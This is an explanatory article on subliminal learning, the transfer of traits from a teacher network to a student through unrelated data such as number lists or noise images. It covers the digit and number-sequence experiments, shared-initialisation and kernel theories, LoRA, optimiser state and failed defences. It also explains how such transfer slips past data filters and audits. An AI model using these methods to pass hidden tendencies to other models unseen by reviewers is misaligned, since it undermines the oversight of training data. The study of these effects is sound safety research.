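# Subliminal transfer of traits through training on unrelated objectives in neural networks

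## What it means for training to change what it did not target

Subliminal transfer, which most researchers call subliminal learning, is the spread of a trait from one neural network to another through training data with no visible connection to it. In the best-known demonstration, a language model instructed to love owls writes lists of random-looking numbers. A second copy of the model, without the instructions, trains on those lists and then often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

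In this literature, a trait is any behaviour, preference or ability of the first network that the training data do not show. A love of owls is a harmless stand-in for more worrying traits. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data for other models. Developers screen such data by reading it or by having another model read it, but this would miss a trait passed on through text that shows no sign of it. Kitkana and Arora (2026) warn in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that a model could pick up harmful tendencies from another model even if every training example is safe.

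### Shared layers, separate heads

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The output of the last internal layer is the network's representation of the input. A head is a final layer that turns this representation into one kind of output. A network can have several heads, such as one that names the object in a photograph and another that estimates its distance. The layers that feed all the heads are called shared layers. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this design to work by Rich Caruana in 1993 and describes it as the most common way to train one network on several tasks.

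A network is trained to reduce its loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Now take a network with two heads. In the notation of Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the shared layers turn an input $x$ into a representation $g(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all their weights, and the heads are two tables of weights $W_z$ and $W_h$:

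$$z = W_z\, g(x;\theta), \qquad h = W_h\, g(x;\theta).$$

Suppose the loss depends only on $h$. Since $W_z$ isn't used to compute $h$, its gradient is zero and training leaves it unchanged. But $\theta$ does have a gradient, and $z$ also depends on $\theta$, so training can still change $z$.

In a toy network, a shared weight of 1 feeds two heads, which multiply by 2 and 3, so an input of 1 gives outputs of 2 and 3. The target for the first head is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope for the shared weight is (2 − 4) × 2 = −4, so a step of size 0.1 takes that weight from 1 to 1.4. The second head's output is now 4.2, although its own weight has not changed. The same thing happens in networks of any size because, as *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) explains, the error of each task flows back through the shared layers and adapts their weights.

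Training on one output should therefore be expected to change another. The puzzle is that in subliminal transfer, the outputs that were not targeted move towards those of a particular other network. The arithmetic above gives no reason for 4.2 to be a better answer than 3 for the second head's purpose, and the natural guess is that a training signal unrelated to a head will make that head's outputs somewhat worse.

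### Distillation and the missing digit

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large network's skill into a smaller network.

A classifier of handwritten digits ends in ten raw scores, or logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that sum to one:

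$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and higher values flatten the probabilities. Distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's whole probability distribution, whereas ordinary training uses only the right answer. A common loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ for teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. *On effects of Knowledge Distillation on Transfer Learning* (2022) describes it as a measure of relative distance between them.

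The wrong answers matter because their probabilities hold information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Both images are clearly 2s, but the probabilities show which one looks more like a 3.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much a student can learn from such numbers on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. Although the student never saw a 3 in training, it made only 206 errors on the test set,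 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes. Most of the errors on threes occurred because a constant that the network adds to the logit for 3 was much too low. Adding 3.5 to that constant raised the student's accuracy on threes to 98.6%. The researchers chose 3.5 for its performance on the test set, so the 98.6% figure is slightly inflated, but the 87% figure does not depend on the correction. When the student trained only on 7s and 8s, its error rate across all ten digits was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after a similar adjustment.

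In an earlier distillation experiment, a student network learned to recognize handwritten threes without being trained on any images of them. This result is a precursor of subliminal transfer, but it is easier to explain. The student's loss still included the logit for 3, so for every 2 and every 8 the student learned from the teacher's estimate of how much the image resembled a 3. Those estimates carried weak information about threes. Cloud and colleagues removed this source of information by leaving the digit logits out of the student's loss.

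### The digit experiment

Their version also uses MNIST, and Kitkana and Arora have repeated it with 100 different random seeds. The network takes the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units, and outputs 13 logits. Ten of these stand for the digits, and the other three are auxiliary logits, which have no assigned meaning.

The teacher and student start as copies of the same randomly initialized network. The teacher trains for five epochs on 50,000 labelled images, with a loss computed only on the ten class logits. Its auxiliary head therefore keeps its initial random weights, but the auxiliary outputs still change because the shared layers beneath them change.

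The student then learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits on 60,000 noise images, with each pixel drawn at random. A softmax turns each network's three logits into probabilities, and the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The student also makes five passes over its data, roughly 300 updates in all. It never receives an image of a digit, a label or a class logit.

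Then the experimenters show each student the 10,000 real test images and read its ten class logits. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The students were right 55.28% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10.48 points across the 100 seeds. The worst run reached 26.31%, still well above chance, and the best reached 76.04%. Because the spread is so wide, comparing two variants of this experiment on one seed each would mean very little.

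The student learns about its teacher only from three probabilities per noise image, which amount to two free numbers because they sum to one. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning Through Noise*, their own study of the experiment, that the student's class head gets no gradient. At test time, the student therefore classifies digits through the class head's random initial weights.

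All of the improvement must therefore happen in the shared layers. Li and colleagues checked this on a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Their ordinary student reached 75.16% accuracy. When they froze the shared layers and trained only the auxiliary head, accuracy was 8.37%, exactly the score of an untrained student, because none of the weights that affect the class logits had changed. When they froze both heads and trained only the shared layers, accuracy was 73.11%.

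Researchers can find out what a student has acquired by measuring its accuracy through the class head or by training a linear probe on its activations, the numbers its layers produce while they process an input. A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts some property from those activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without affecting it. They also found that on MNIST, a probe on the raw pixels had a test error of 8%, while one on the layers of a network with random weights had an error of 2%. A layer can thus make digits easy to read before any training, so a probe that reads digits in a student is evidence of what the student learned only when compared with the same probe on the student's starting weights.

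### Language models, fine-tuning and LoRA

The second standard experiment uses language models, which lack the first experiment's division into heads. A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, groups of digits) and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and the contributions of all earlier layers.

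A single output head at the top of the model converts the residual stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, including "owl" and "087". The model's animal preferences and its way of continuing a list of numbers therefore depend on the same layers and the same head. Brockers and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to isolating the mechanism in language models, so they work with digits instead.

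Developers seldom train a language model from nothing. They take an existing one, the reference model, and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight table $W_0$, the fine-tuned version is

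$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. The number $r$ is the rank, and it caps how many independent directions of change the update can contain. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that many of these studies use, has a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. A square table of that width holds about 12.8 million weights, and a LoRA update of rank 8 describes its change with 57,344 numbers, less than half a percent. On GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning, with results of similar or better quality. The saving explains why LoRA is so common in research on open models. Whether it also has a hand in producing the effect is one of the disputed points.

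### The number-sequence experiment

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure as a short pipeline, and the whole field follows it with small variations.

1. The experimenters give the reference model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation: "You love cats. You think about cats all the time", and more in that vein. The model with this prompt is the teacher.
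2. They ask the teacher thousands of times to continue a sequence of numbers. Feng and colleagues give a typical request, which starts from 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits, and nothing else.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
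5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in many different wordings, and count how often the teacher's animal turns up.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B. Of 15,000 answers from the cat-loving teacher, 14,853 passed the filter, and they trained the student on up to 10,000 of these using rank-8 LoRA. The model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers before training and in 91.1% afterwards.

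This jump alone does not show that the trait was transferred, because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals for other reasons. The experimenters therefore trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The control named the cat in 2.9% of its answers, so the rise must come from something in the numbers produced by the teacher with the cat preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) defines transfer as the amount by which a student exceeds its control.

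The 91% figure for cats in Qwen is unusually high. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins in the same model, or for any of the animals they tried in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The measured effect also depends on the question, and a study that scores only one-word replies can miss most of the transfer. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

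The digit student trains on the teacher's auxiliary probabilities, which is distillation on soft labels, while the number student trains only on tokens sampled from the teacher, or hard labels. Any change the cat-loving prompt makes to the teacher's probabilities for the next number can therefore reach the student only through thousands of random draws.

### What carries the trait, and through what

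Cloud and colleagues also tested traits other than animal preferences, and found that students picked up traits from teacher-written computer code and step-by-step reasoning as well as from numbers, even after filters had removed explicit references to the traits. They concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. They based this on a theorem about networks with shared starting weights and on experiments that found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Later studies have obtained transfer between models that differ, though it was often much weaker, and researchers now disagree about how similar the teacher and student must be.

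That disagreement depends on what the numbers contain. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) distinguishes two possibilities. A model prompted to love cats might write more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. This link would be semantic. The model would have learned it from its training texts, so another model with similar training could pick it up, and a good enough audit of the data might find it. Alternatively, the prompt might change the numbers through accidental, meaningless connections in the weights. Only a network with the same accidental connections could then acquire a fondness for cats from the numbers, and there would be nothing for an audit to find.

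Cloud and colleagues leaned towards the view that the link between the data and the trait is accidental. They asked other language models to judge the data, and they also put the numbers in a model's prompt as examples, without training on them. Neither method revealed the trait. This evidence is only suggestive because, as Hadley and Gultepe concede, a meaningful signal could be too faint for such tests. If the link is accidental, the harder puzzle is how data without meaning can pass on a trait as meaningful as love of cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) call this the central mystery of the subject in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

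Researchers therefore disagree about what in the data carries the trait and what in the network it passes through. The proposed carriers in the data range from a few telltale tokens to how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. In the network, Cloud and colleagues point to the starting weights that teacher and student share, Brockers and colleagues to matching output heads, and Blank and colleagues to a single direction in the residual stream. Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is so general. In their experiments it disappeared under full fine-tuning, and they consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA.

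## Shared starting weights as the cause

Cloud and colleagues attribute subliminal transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A network with a million weights can be pictured as a point in a space with a million dimensions, and training moves that point. As the teacher acquires its trait, it moves, and all its outputs change a little, including those unrelated to the trait. A student that learns to reproduce some of those changes has to move too, and because it started from the same point, it tends to move in roughly the same direction as the teacher.

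Shared starting weights would explain how the student learns to classify digits without being trained on the digit outputs. The student's auxiliary targets look arbitrary, but they come from a teacher that started with the same weights and was then trained on digits. The error that the student corrects is therefore the change in the auxiliary outputs caused by the teacher's training.

### One step towards the teacher

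Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $D$ the teacher's displacement from them, so the teacher ends up at $\theta_0 + D$. For a given input, let $J$ be the Jacobian of the auxiliary output $h$ at $\theta_0$, the table of how fast each auxiliary output changes with each weight. If $D$ is small, the teacher's auxiliary output differs from the student's by about $JD$.

The student's loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Its gradient at the start is $-J^\top J D$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the student by

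$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J D.$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, |JD|^2 \ge 0.$$

The product is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the student's step never points away from the teacher. It is zero only if $JD = 0$, which means that the teacher's movement did not change the auxiliary output. In that case the student's output already matches the teacher's, so the student's weights do not change.

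Suppose also that the teacher took a single gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on its own loss $L$, so that $D = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes the teacher's loss by

$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, D \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, |JD|^2 \le 0.$$

To first order (ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the step size), the student cannot get worse at the teacher's task. The derivation does not depend on what the inputs are, so the result holds even if they are noise.

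A network with two shared weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0, and for an input $x$ the shared layer outputs $(ax, bx)$. The class head is (1, 1), so the class output is $(a+b)x$, and the auxiliary head is (1, 0), so the auxiliary output is $ax$. The teacher is trained to give a class output of 1 for input 1. Its gradient is (−1, −1), so a step of size 0.5 moves the shared weights to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the class output 1.

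The student never sees that example. It is trained to match the teacher's auxiliary output at input 2, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its gradient is (−2, 0), and a step of size 0.25 takes it to (0.5, 0), where its auxiliary output matches exactly. Its class output at input 1 has risen from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the example's answer of 1. In the formula, $J$ is (2, 0) and $JD$ is 1, so $\eta|JD|^2$ is 0.25, which equals the inner product of the student's weight change (0.5, 0) and the teacher's (0.5, 0.5).

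With an auxiliary head of (1, −1), nothing transfers. The teacher's auxiliary output is now $(a-b)x$, which is still 0 because training raised both of the teacher's weights equally, so the student already matches it.

The shared start matters in this example too. With the same auxiliary head (1, 0), a student that starts at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) happens to have the correct class output at input 1 already. But its auxiliary output at input 2 is 2, while the target is 1. Matching the target moves the student to (0.5, 0), which halves its class output. This step has a negative inner product with $D$. The guarantee no longer holds because the student is correcting the difference between two unrelated starting points as well as the teacher's movement.

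### How much of the teacher's movement is visible

The guarantee is often described as holding for a single step only, which undersells it slightly. Let $F$ be the average of $J^\top J$ over the training inputs. If $J$ stayed constant during training, the student's displacement after $k$ steps would be

$$\left[I - (I - \eta F)^k\right] D.$$

For a small enough $\eta$, the bracket scales each component of $D$ along the eigenvectors of $F$ by a factor between 0 and 1, so the student's displacement would still never point away from the teacher's. Long training would recover every part of $D$ that affects the auxiliary outputs. In a real run, $J$ changes as the weights move, so the guarantee no longer holds.

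In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) computed how much of a teacher's displacement from its starting weights can be recovered from its auxiliary outputs. They used a digit network with 128 hidden units and six meaningless auxiliary outputs, along with the 102,400 noise inputs on which the student trained. They solved for the smallest weight change that would reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on those inputs to first order. This change contained 93% of the teacher's displacement, measured along the direction that matters for recognising digits.

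Transfer can be very weak even when student and teacher share starting weights. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They then trained the teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the unaltered network, so it had the same starting weights as the teacher, as the theorem requires. It was trained only to match the teacher's ten digit logits on digit images. Convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, passed on practically none of the swap. A narrow ordinary network with four hidden units passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. These real networks are in roughly the same position as the toy student with the auxiliary head (1, −1). Brockers and colleagues correctly describe the case of no alignment in the original theorem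 as having measure zero, meaning that it would take an exact coincidence, but $|JD|^2$ can be positive and still far too small to matter.

### Predicting transfer before the student trains

If the geometry is right, the student's first update should predict how much it will learn. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested this on the digit experiment. His predictor, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement. It can be computed once the teacher is trained, without training the student.

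Madl compared 54 kinds of noise that differed in properties such as average brightness, smoothness and the number of independent patterns they contained. Ranking them by coverage gave almost the same order as ranking them by the student's final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The length of the first update did not predict accuracy; noise with a large constant component produced large gradients but inaccurate students. How closely the student finally matched the auxiliary outputs did not predict its accuracy either.

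Madl then fixed the relation between coverage and accuracy, picked five new kinds of noise and wrote down predictions before training any student on them. The predictions were off by about six percentage points on average. One of the five contained only fine-grained variation, and he had expected it to fail because digits seemed to be smooth shapes. The accuracy predicted from its coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. He noted afterwards that edges and strokes are fine detail too. He also blended a poor kind of noise with a good one at constant overall strength. As the blend raised coverage from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

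These cosines are surprisingly small. A cosine of 0.056, enough for an accuracy above 80%, corresponds to an angle of nearly 87 degrees, so the update points only very slightly towards the teacher. Part of the reason is that $J^\top J$ amplifies the few directions to which the auxiliary outputs are most sensitive. A single step mostly follows those directions, and the rest of $D$ emerges only over many steps. The first update can therefore be almost at right angles to the relevant displacement even when the auxiliary outputs are sensitive to 93% of it.

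Madl computed the relevant overlap for teachers and students that started from different random weights. It was zero or negative in every case, so the theory predicted that no ability would transfer, and the students performed at chance. Li and colleagues got the same result with their smaller network, where a student with its own starting weights scored 9.52%, close to the untrained score of 8.37%.

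When teachers were trained on scrambled labels, in which one digit consistently stood for another, their students inherited the scrambled labelling without ever seeing those labels. This is Madl's most direct evidence against the alternative explanation that training on noise makes digits easier to read by improving a network's features in general, because a general improvement would not produce a specific set of wrong answers.

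The formula for the first update is an approximation, which Madl tested on teachers trained for one, five or ten epochs. It predicted the part of the update that lies along $D$ to within about 1% of the measured value. It predicted the direction of the whole update less well, and the cosine between prediction and measurement fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further. Zhang and Chen saw what looks like the same weakness. When they raised the teacher's learning rate, and with it the distance the teacher travelled, student accuracy first rose and then fell. The signal is faint when the teacher has barely moved and gets stronger with distance, but when the teacher has moved very far, the signal no longer points reliably back along its path, because many different changes in the weights could produce the same auxiliary outputs. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer also collapses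 in networks with a very wide last hidden layer, even when teacher and student start out identical.

### The kernel account

The one-step theorem shows that the student moves toward the teacher in weight space, but it does not describe how the student's class logits change along the way. Li and colleagues study how the effect reaches the outputs.

Their main tool is a kernel, a table that measures how much learning about one input affects another. Let $J_g(x)$ be the Jacobian of the shared representation for input $x$. For a digit $x_o$ and a noise input $x_u$, the kernel is

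$$K(x_o, x_u) = J_g(x_o)\, J_g(x_u)^\top.$$

If it is zero, the weight changes that alter the representation of the noise have no first-order effect on the representation of the digit. Now let the teacher take one step of size $\eta_T$ on the digit, and let the student take one step of size $\eta$ to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise. With $W_z$ for the class head and $W_h$ for the auxiliary head, the student's class logits for the digit change by

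$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell, \qquad M = W_z\, K(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^\top,$$

where $\nabla_z \ell$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the class logits.

Read from right to left, the product follows the teacher's error on the digit through the class head into the shared layers, through the kernel to the noise input, and out at the auxiliary head. The student's update then carries it back along the same route. The return path is the transpose of the outward path, so the product has the form $MM^\top$ and is positive semi-definite. Multiplying by such a matrix never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. The student's logits therefore either move in a direction that lowers the loss on that digit or don't move at all.

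In the toy network, the kernel between inputs 1 and 2 is twice the identity, so $M = 2$ and $MM^\top = 4$. The teacher's gradient at its class output was −1, so the change is 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the earlier result. With the auxiliary head (1, −1), $M$ is zero, so the change is also zero.

This guarantee covers only the image on which the teacher took its step, but digit recognition requires the student to classify new images correctly. For a new image, the kernel between the student's training inputs and that image no longer mirrors the kernel between the teacher's image and those inputs. The student's success on a test set therefore depends on different images of the same digit having similar kernels, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

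The factor $W_h^\top W_h$ in the middle of the full product has rank at most equal to the number of auxiliary outputs. So with a hidden layer of 100 units and three auxiliary outputs, a single noise input can pass on at most three directions out of 100. With many random outputs, the factor approaches a multiple of the identity and all directions are passed on. Li and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 100. The student's accuracy rose steeply at first, levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 outputs, and peaked at about 83%, compared with 96% for the teacher.

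An informal analysis of the digit network also supports this explanation. It compared the principal components of the student's last hidden layer, the directions that account for most of the variation in its weights, with those of the untrained network. The number of components that stood out roughly matched the number of auxiliary logits the student was trained on. This suggests that a student with three auxiliary logits learns roughly three new directions, and that the class head can make some use of them because it has not changed since the start.

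The limit applies to each noise input separately, however, rather than to training as a whole. Brockers and colleagues trained students on a single auxiliary output and still reached about 83% accuracy by using a very large number of noise inputs. If the limit applied to training as a whole, one direction would have to separate ten digits, which is hard to believe. Different inputs activate different hidden units, so the same auxiliary output provides different information about the shared layers for each input, and this information accumulates over training. Extra inputs can therefore make up for much of the shortage of outputs, but not all of it. With a single output, accuracy peaked at that 83% and then declined as the number of noise inputs grew further.

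Li and colleagues found that a student learns more about digits from the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise than from those on images of digits. Uniform and Gaussian noise worked best, real MNIST images were worse, images with shuffled pixels were worse still or useless, and a constant grey image failed. They use the kernel to explain that noise varies in every direction and so has some overlap with any digit, whereas structured images vary in only a few directions and leave most of the shared layers unchanged.

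The explanation is convincing for the grey image but less so for real digits, because the kernel between one digit and another should, if anything, be large. A more careful version is that digit images thoroughly probe the directions they share but barely probe others that the student also needs. Unstructured noise is not always best either. Brockers and colleagues had to use smooth, cloud-like noise for convolutional students because independent random pixels did not reliably activate them. Computing the alignment for the inputs at hand, as Madl does, seems safer than relying on any general rule about which inputs are rich enough.

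### Hundreds of small pushes

In practice, a student takes hundreds of steps, and the first one moves it away from the shared starting point. To check whether the alignment persists, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's distillation loss with the gradient of its loss on 10,000 held-out digit images at every step. A positive inner product means that a step that improves the match on auxiliary logits also improves digit recognition.

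The inner product was positive on 78.1% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would typically have a cosine of around ±0.002. So the alignment is real, but each step is almost entirely unrelated to digits. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the students' digit loss also fell fastest.

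Then they removed it. Whenever the two gradients were positively aligned, they subtracted from the distillation gradient $g_d$ its component along the digit gradient $g_t$:

$$\tilde g_d = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{|g_t|^2}\, g_t.$$

Average accuracy over 100 seeds fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, which is chance, while the distillation loss followed the same curve as before. The unchanged loss curve fits the algebra, since the subtraction reduces first-order progress on distillation by a fraction equal to the squared cosine, which is about 0.006% for a cosine of 0.0075. The student can thus learn the distillation task without learning anything about digits.

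If a student improves at digits through many small gradient steps, those steps must on average be aligned with the digit gradient, whatever the reason for the improvement. Measuring the alignment therefore does little more than confirm that the student improved. The subtraction is more informative because it shows that the effect runs through first-order terms rather than the curvature of the loss, and that distillation does not need the aligned part. But it was one-sided. Steps that were harmful to digit recognition were left unchanged, and the students' digit loss rose markedly, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from uncompensated harm. Neither result explains why the alignment exists, which requires a comparison with students that start from different weights. Li and colleagues tracked a related quantity over 1,500 steps and found it noisy but persistently positive with a shared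 start, and close to zero without one.

Li and colleagues also suggest why such weak alignment adds up. They split each change in the student's logits into the positive semi-definite part, a part due to Jacobian drift, and a part due to the teacher's training on other images. The last two may be much larger at any given step, but if they behave like zero-mean noise, they cancel over time while the first accumulates. This cancellation is an assumption, though the measured trajectories are consistent with it.

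The subtraction can serve as a defence only if the defender already knows the trait and has examples of it, because computing the digit gradient requires labelled digits. Liminal training, a method that weakens the alignment without requiring knowledge of the trait, left most of the transfer in place.

The theorem assumes plain gradient steps, but Kitkana and Arora, like nearly everyone else, used Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight separately. A rescaled step can in principle point away from the teacher even when the gradient step would not. The running average can also carry the effects of earlier training into later steps. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained small language models on numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls, then copied only this running average into a matched control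 model. The copying left the control's weights and outputs unchanged, but as the control went on training on unrelated data, it began to diverge from an untouched control.

The divergence's effect on behaviour depended on the later training. Xu carried the same stored difference through three continuations of training, two of them designed to have opposite effects. The model's preference for the owl, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, changed by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. Even among 42 ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data, 13 ended with a negative effect. These results fit poorly with any account that treats a push towards the teacher as simply a push towards the trait. However, Xu could predict the sign in all 42 cases with a first-order calculation that followed the difference through every later step. The linear reasoning behind the theorem works fairly well here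 if it covers the whole course of training and includes the optimiser.

### From digit networks to language models

Li and colleagues argue that the kernel account extends to language models, with the transformer layers acting as the shared layers and the vocabulary head as the auxiliary head. Since a vocabulary has far more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, the rank limit should disappear. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the cat-loving teacher. Students named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on number sequences, 63.1% after training on the teacher's replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions. They also trained students to copy the teacher's last hidden state on a few randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. Copying two to five dimensions produced a cat rate of 50–63%, while copying one produced about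 6%.

The three kinds of data fall in the order the account predicts, but this is weak evidence because the experiment covers only one animal and one model, and the texts differ in length and content as well as in how broadly they probe the network. The argument about rank is also incomplete. A full-rank vocabulary head lets every direction through, but not equally, and the heads of trained models are far from random. In Madl's experiments, related words such as "seven" and "eight" had similar entries in the head, and that similarity determined which words a student came to prefer.

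A more basic mismatch is that the theorem applies directly only when the teacher acquired its trait by fine-tuning. In the standard number experiment, the teacher is the reference model with a system prompt. Its weights are identical to the student's, so $D$ is zero and the theorem implies nothing about the transfer. The prompt may well act like a small change to the weights, with the student moving towards a hypothetical teacher that has the changed weights, but the existence and size of that change would still need explaining.

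Language models also do not behave as the theorem would suggest under the conditions it assumes, which are plain gradient descent on all the weights. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in three language models when they fine-tuned all the weights. They also found none with plain gradient descent, although it reached a similarly low training loss. In the digit network, by contrast, Madl found the same relation between coverage and accuracy when he used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The null results do not refute the theorem, because it guarantees only a non-negative push, but they suggest that in these models the guaranteed push is too weak to account for the effect on its own.

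Madl tried to measure that push in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, using teachers fine-tuned to agree with a user's false claims or to contradict true ones. During training, the cosine between the student's displacement and the teacher's grew from about 0.04 to 0.11. Removing the component along the teacher's direction from the trained student left 80–88% of the transferred behaviour, whereas shrinking the student's whole displacement by the same amount barely reduced the behaviour. The shared direction therefore contributes more to the behaviour than its size would suggest, but most of the behaviour doesn't depend on it. The geometry mattered even less for single-word preferences, which also passed between models with independent starting weights.

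### Winning tickets in the starting weights

A looser version of the argument draws on the older lottery-ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large random network contains a few small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone from their original starting weights. On this reading, the teacher stores its trait mainly in such a subnetwork, and the student's updates concentrate on the same weights because they are just as useful to the student. If the student has a different random start, its winning tickets lie elsewhere, so its updates concentrate on different weights from the ones that store the teacher's trait.

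This explanation is usually paired with the idea that networks that share their early training can often be joined by a straight line in weight space along which the loss stays low. If this holds for a student and its teacher, the student can move towards the teacher without performing badly along the way. That would help explain why the one-step result remains useful over a whole training run.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is consistent with the failure of transfer between different starts and with the failure of filtering, since removing every mention of owls from the data doesn't change the starting weights. But the one-step theorem predicts both without any assumption about small subnetworks. The hypothesis also holds less well in large networks, where the subnetworks generally reach full accuracy only if researchers reset them to a point early in training rather than to the original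 random weights. A direct test would copy only the supposed ticket into an otherwise fresh network and check whether transfer returns. The closest existing evidence is unfavourable. Brockers and colleagues gave students new random weights in their hidden layers, which should destroy any ticket there, but with enough auxiliary outputs the students still learned to recognise digits.

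## Compatible output layers as the cause

The students with redrawn hidden layers come from a study by Brockers and colleagues, who propose an alternative to the shared-start explanation. They argue that the teacher and student need to share only their output heads. The standard digit experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a student that starts as a copy of the teacher's starting network also has the same heads.

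To separate them, they built a version in which they could give each part of the student new random weights independently. It has the usual two hidden layers of 256 units, but ten auxiliary outputs instead of three. The student trains for five epochs, each on 60,000 fresh noise images, to minimise the squared difference between its auxiliary outputs and the teacher's. Their results are averages over 20 seeds.

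### Recovering the representation and reading it

Their theory has two conditions. The student must end up with roughly the teacher's representation of a digit, although it has seen only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise. For this the two auxiliary heads have to be compatible. The student's class head, which gets no training, must then be able to read that representation. Since the teacher's class head changes while the teacher learns digits, the student's initial head has to resemble the teacher's final one:

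$$W_z^{\text{student, start}} \approx W_z^{\text{teacher, end}}.$$

The two-weight network shows the effect of an incompatible class head. Matching the auxiliary output moved the student's shared weights to (0.5, 0), and the class head (1, 1) then gave a class output of 0.5 for input 1. With a class head of (−1, 1), the same shared weights give −0.5. The student has learned as much about the teacher as before, but its class output has moved away from the correct value of 1.

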